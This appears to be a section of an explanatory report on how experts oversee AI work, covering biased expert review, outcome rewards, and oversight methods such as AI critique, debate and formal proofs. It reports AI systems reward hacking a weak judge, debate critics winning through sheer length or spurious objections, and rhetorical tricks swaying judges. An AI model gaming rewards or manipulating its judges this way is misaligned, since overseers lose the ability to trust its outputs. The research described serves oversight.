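In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI grader's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so their final ratings hardly reflected what they had noticed.

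Warnings about an AI's reliability can help experts who use its suggestions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT suggestions that were wrong in half the cases. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues together, it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light would also fail on any mistake that all the models shared.

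The simplest defence is for experts to record their own verdict before they see the system's. They should also open the cited sources, and the developer should plant errors to measure how many the experts catch. Using an automated grader instead doesn't remove the weakness, because models also defer to authority. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), five models reconsidered their answers after seeing disagreement attributed to an expert. Their accuracy fell from 87.3% to 79.3% in medicine and from 85.9% to 77.0% in law. Four other models, tested on a smaller set of questions, lost about three percentage points in medicine and five in law.

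### Judging before the outcome is known

Experts' approvals are often predictions, such as a lawyer's that a contract clause will hold up in court or a scientist's that a research plan will produce something useful. A model trained on these judgements learns what experts expect to succeed, which may differ from what does succeed, especially in fields where experts seldom find out whether their predictions were right.

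Mathematics makes it easy to compare a judge's rewards with rewards for correct answers, because the true answer is available immediately. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the same Google model on competition-style problems in several ways. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% when a weaker AI judge provided the rewards, and at 77.3% when it was rewarded for matching the true answer. The judge-trained model's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising.

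The one disadvantage of training on true answers was a wider gap between the model's reward on problems it had practised and its reward on new ones. A developer who trains on outcomes therefore still needs to test the system on new cases.

Real outcomes are much harder to learn from than answers to mathematics problems. They can arrive years later, by which time the system, the patients and the available treatments may have changed. They also depend partly on luck. The daughter's father may bleed after excellent advice, or take both drugs for a month without harm after terrible advice.

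Telling good advice from luck takes many cases. If one kind of reply reduces the rate of serious harm from 4% to 2%, a developer would need about 1,140 patients for each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A physician might see within a couple of minutes which reply was better.

Training methods such as GRPO compare several replies to the same question, but a patient can receive only one of them, so the others have no outcome. Banks similarly never learn whether the loan applicants they rejected would have repaid. The developer can train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but that model is another grader that training can exploit.

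Outcomes also mislead when the system gives different advice to different kinds of people. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Harmed after advice to go to hospital now | Harmed after advice to see a doctor tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 40 of 400 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 100 (1%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |
| All patients | 41 of 500 (8.2%) | 24 of 500 (4.8%) |

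Suppose going to hospital halves the risk of a bad outcome for seriously ill patients and makes no difference to the others. Patients advised to go still have worse outcomes overall, because most of them were seriously ill. This is confounding, and a reward based on overall outcomes would teach the model to advise seriously ill patients to stay at home.

Adjusting for severity would fix the problem in this example, but only because the table includes how ill everyone was. Real records often leave out what led to the advice. Random assignment avoids the problem where it is ethical. For instance, when experts consider two replies equally acceptable, the developer can randomly choose which one each user receives.

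The developer also has to choose the right outcome to reward. If a health chatbot earns a reward whenever a patient doesn't come back, it can earn that reward by discouraging people from seeking help. Satisfaction ratings arrive quickly, but they measure whether the user liked the advice, not whether it worked.

Outcomes are usually more useful for correcting the experts' standard than for scoring individual answers. Experts can judge an answer by what was knowable at the time, which removes much of the effect of luck on the score. Outcomes collected across many patients can then show whether the experts' criteria favour the right treatments, as they did in the heart-drug trial.

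### More work than experts can read

AI can produce expert-level work far faster than experts can check it. Astra solved the problems in TheoPhysEval for $116, or about $2.30 each. The specialists made mistakes in their own solutions, which suggests that a quick look isn't always enough to check one, though checking may still take less time than solving.

There may not be enough qualified people to check test questions for faults. Ansari and colleagues could examine only 56 of the 70 problems in one of their tests, partly because they lacked experts in the right subfields. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* calls it prohibitively expensive to find faulty questions by hand, since MMLU alone has more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

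Checking a sample of the work reduces the number of reports an expert must read, but doesn't make each report any shorter. If an AI writes a thousand 200-page reports, an expert who checks only ten still has 2,000 pages to read. In addition, a mistake on page 12 may matter only because of an assumption on page 170.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research. The table sets out the main proposals.

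| Method | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written criticism | Experts who know less than the system or have too little time | The criticism may be wrong |
| Splitting work into checkable parts | Experts who have too little time or might be persuaded | Every part may pass while the whole is wrong |
| Debate between models | Experts who know less than the system or might be persuaded | Style can sway the judge |
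| Training strong models on weaker supervision | Experts who know less than the system or have too little time | The model may learn the supervisor's consistent mistakes |
| Computer-checked proofs | Knowledge, persuasion and time, in mathematics and some software | Most professional work has no formal statement to prove |

None of these methods reveals an outcome that hasn't happened yet. At best, they help experts predict it more accurately.

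### AI-written criticism

A second model can read a long report and flag possible faults, so the expert has to check only a few passages. For example, it might flag a valuation that uses one interest rate on page 12 and another on page 170. The expert can confirm the mismatch in a minute but might have taken hours to find it.

Critics may improve along with the systems they criticise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models produced answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task.

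*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a weak model's comments could improve a stronger model's answers, even when the comments gave only a general direction for revision. Misleading comments, however, could leave the answers worse than they would have been without any. This suggests that experts could usefully criticise work they couldn't have produced, provided somebody checks that their comments improve it.

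*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for a person and an AI to judge better together than either does alone. They must make different mistakes, and there must be a way to use the difference. A developer can plant errors in sample reports and compare how many the expert finds alone, how many the AI critic finds alone, and how many they find together. If the pair finds no more than the AI does alone, the expert's time is better spent on other work.

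### Splitting work into checkable parts

Another approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes methods in which people supervise the simpler parts and then combine the results. It also cites research in mathematics in which checking each step of a model's reasoning worked better than checking only the final answer.

For a legal memo, one person could check that each cited case exists, and another could check that each case supports the sentence that cites it. A senior lawyer would then need to judge only whether the conclusion follows. That step may be the hardest, and checking citations does not replace it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says that the open-ended tasks given to AI agents often lack steps with a verifiable answer.

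Sometimes a task can be changed to make it checkable. Chandra and colleagues added specific values to problems whose answers were formulas, so that a program could compare numbers instead of asking a language model whether two formulas matched. This still needed care, because two of the problems turned out not to specify every convention.

Several checks can also be more reliable than one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who tests an AI's claims over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If each check has a 20% chance of missing a false claim, three independent checks would all miss it 0.8% of the time. But if the person misses it because of something they don't know, further checks that rely on the same knowledge will miss it too, and the chance of missing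 it stays close to 20%.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers, or one model criticises the other's answer, and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent has a reason to expose it.

Kenton and colleagues used debate to train the mathematics model described above. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another argued against it, and the weaker judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The writer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. The model also stayed near its peak for much longer, which may matter more when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

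The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but it would also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated fault. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar project in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

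Debate may help people more than it helps weak models, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports. It also found that a single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy, which was 51.25% before the advice and 48.75% after. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who saw most of the benefit appear as the writer and critic trained. Reading a single debate may not help a judge who can't follow it.

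Style can still sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AI models. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The team kept only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so tricks might have a smaller effect in ordinary debates. The participants were members of the public, and specialists judging work in their own field might resist jargon better.

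Debate probably also becomes less effective as the gap between system and judge widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. In all four, the success rate fell as the system became stronger.

### Training strong models on weaker supervision

A strong model can avoid some of the mistakes in its training data. Suppose junior doctors label thousands of scans and get 15% of them wrong in no particular pattern. A strong model may learn what the correct labels have in common and end up more accurate than the doctors. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and *DC-W2S* (2026) cites experiments in which strong models outperformed their weaker supervisors.

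Recent papers try to identify which labels are reliable. *DC-W2S* selects the most useful examples from noisy supervision of biological reasoning. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates how far to trust the weak teacher before training begins, and its full title describes the transfer from that teacher as "near-lossless". Both methods would save expert time if they let developers use cheaper labels for most cases and specialists for the rest.

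Training on expert judgement is weakest where experts share a misconception, because a strong model can learn a consistent mistake as easily as the truth. Testing the model on a small set of cases with confirmed outcomes is the best way to find out which it has learned.

### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a program can sometimes replace the expert judge. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or on anyone understanding why it works, and the program can check far more steps than a person could. Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow, for which OpenAI published a formal proof.

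People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would pass. Reading the statement usually takes much less time than following the proof.

The same approach works for software with precise requirements. A proof could show that a prescribing program never recommends more than a stated maximum dose, but not that the maximum is safe for a particular patient or that the patient needs the drug.
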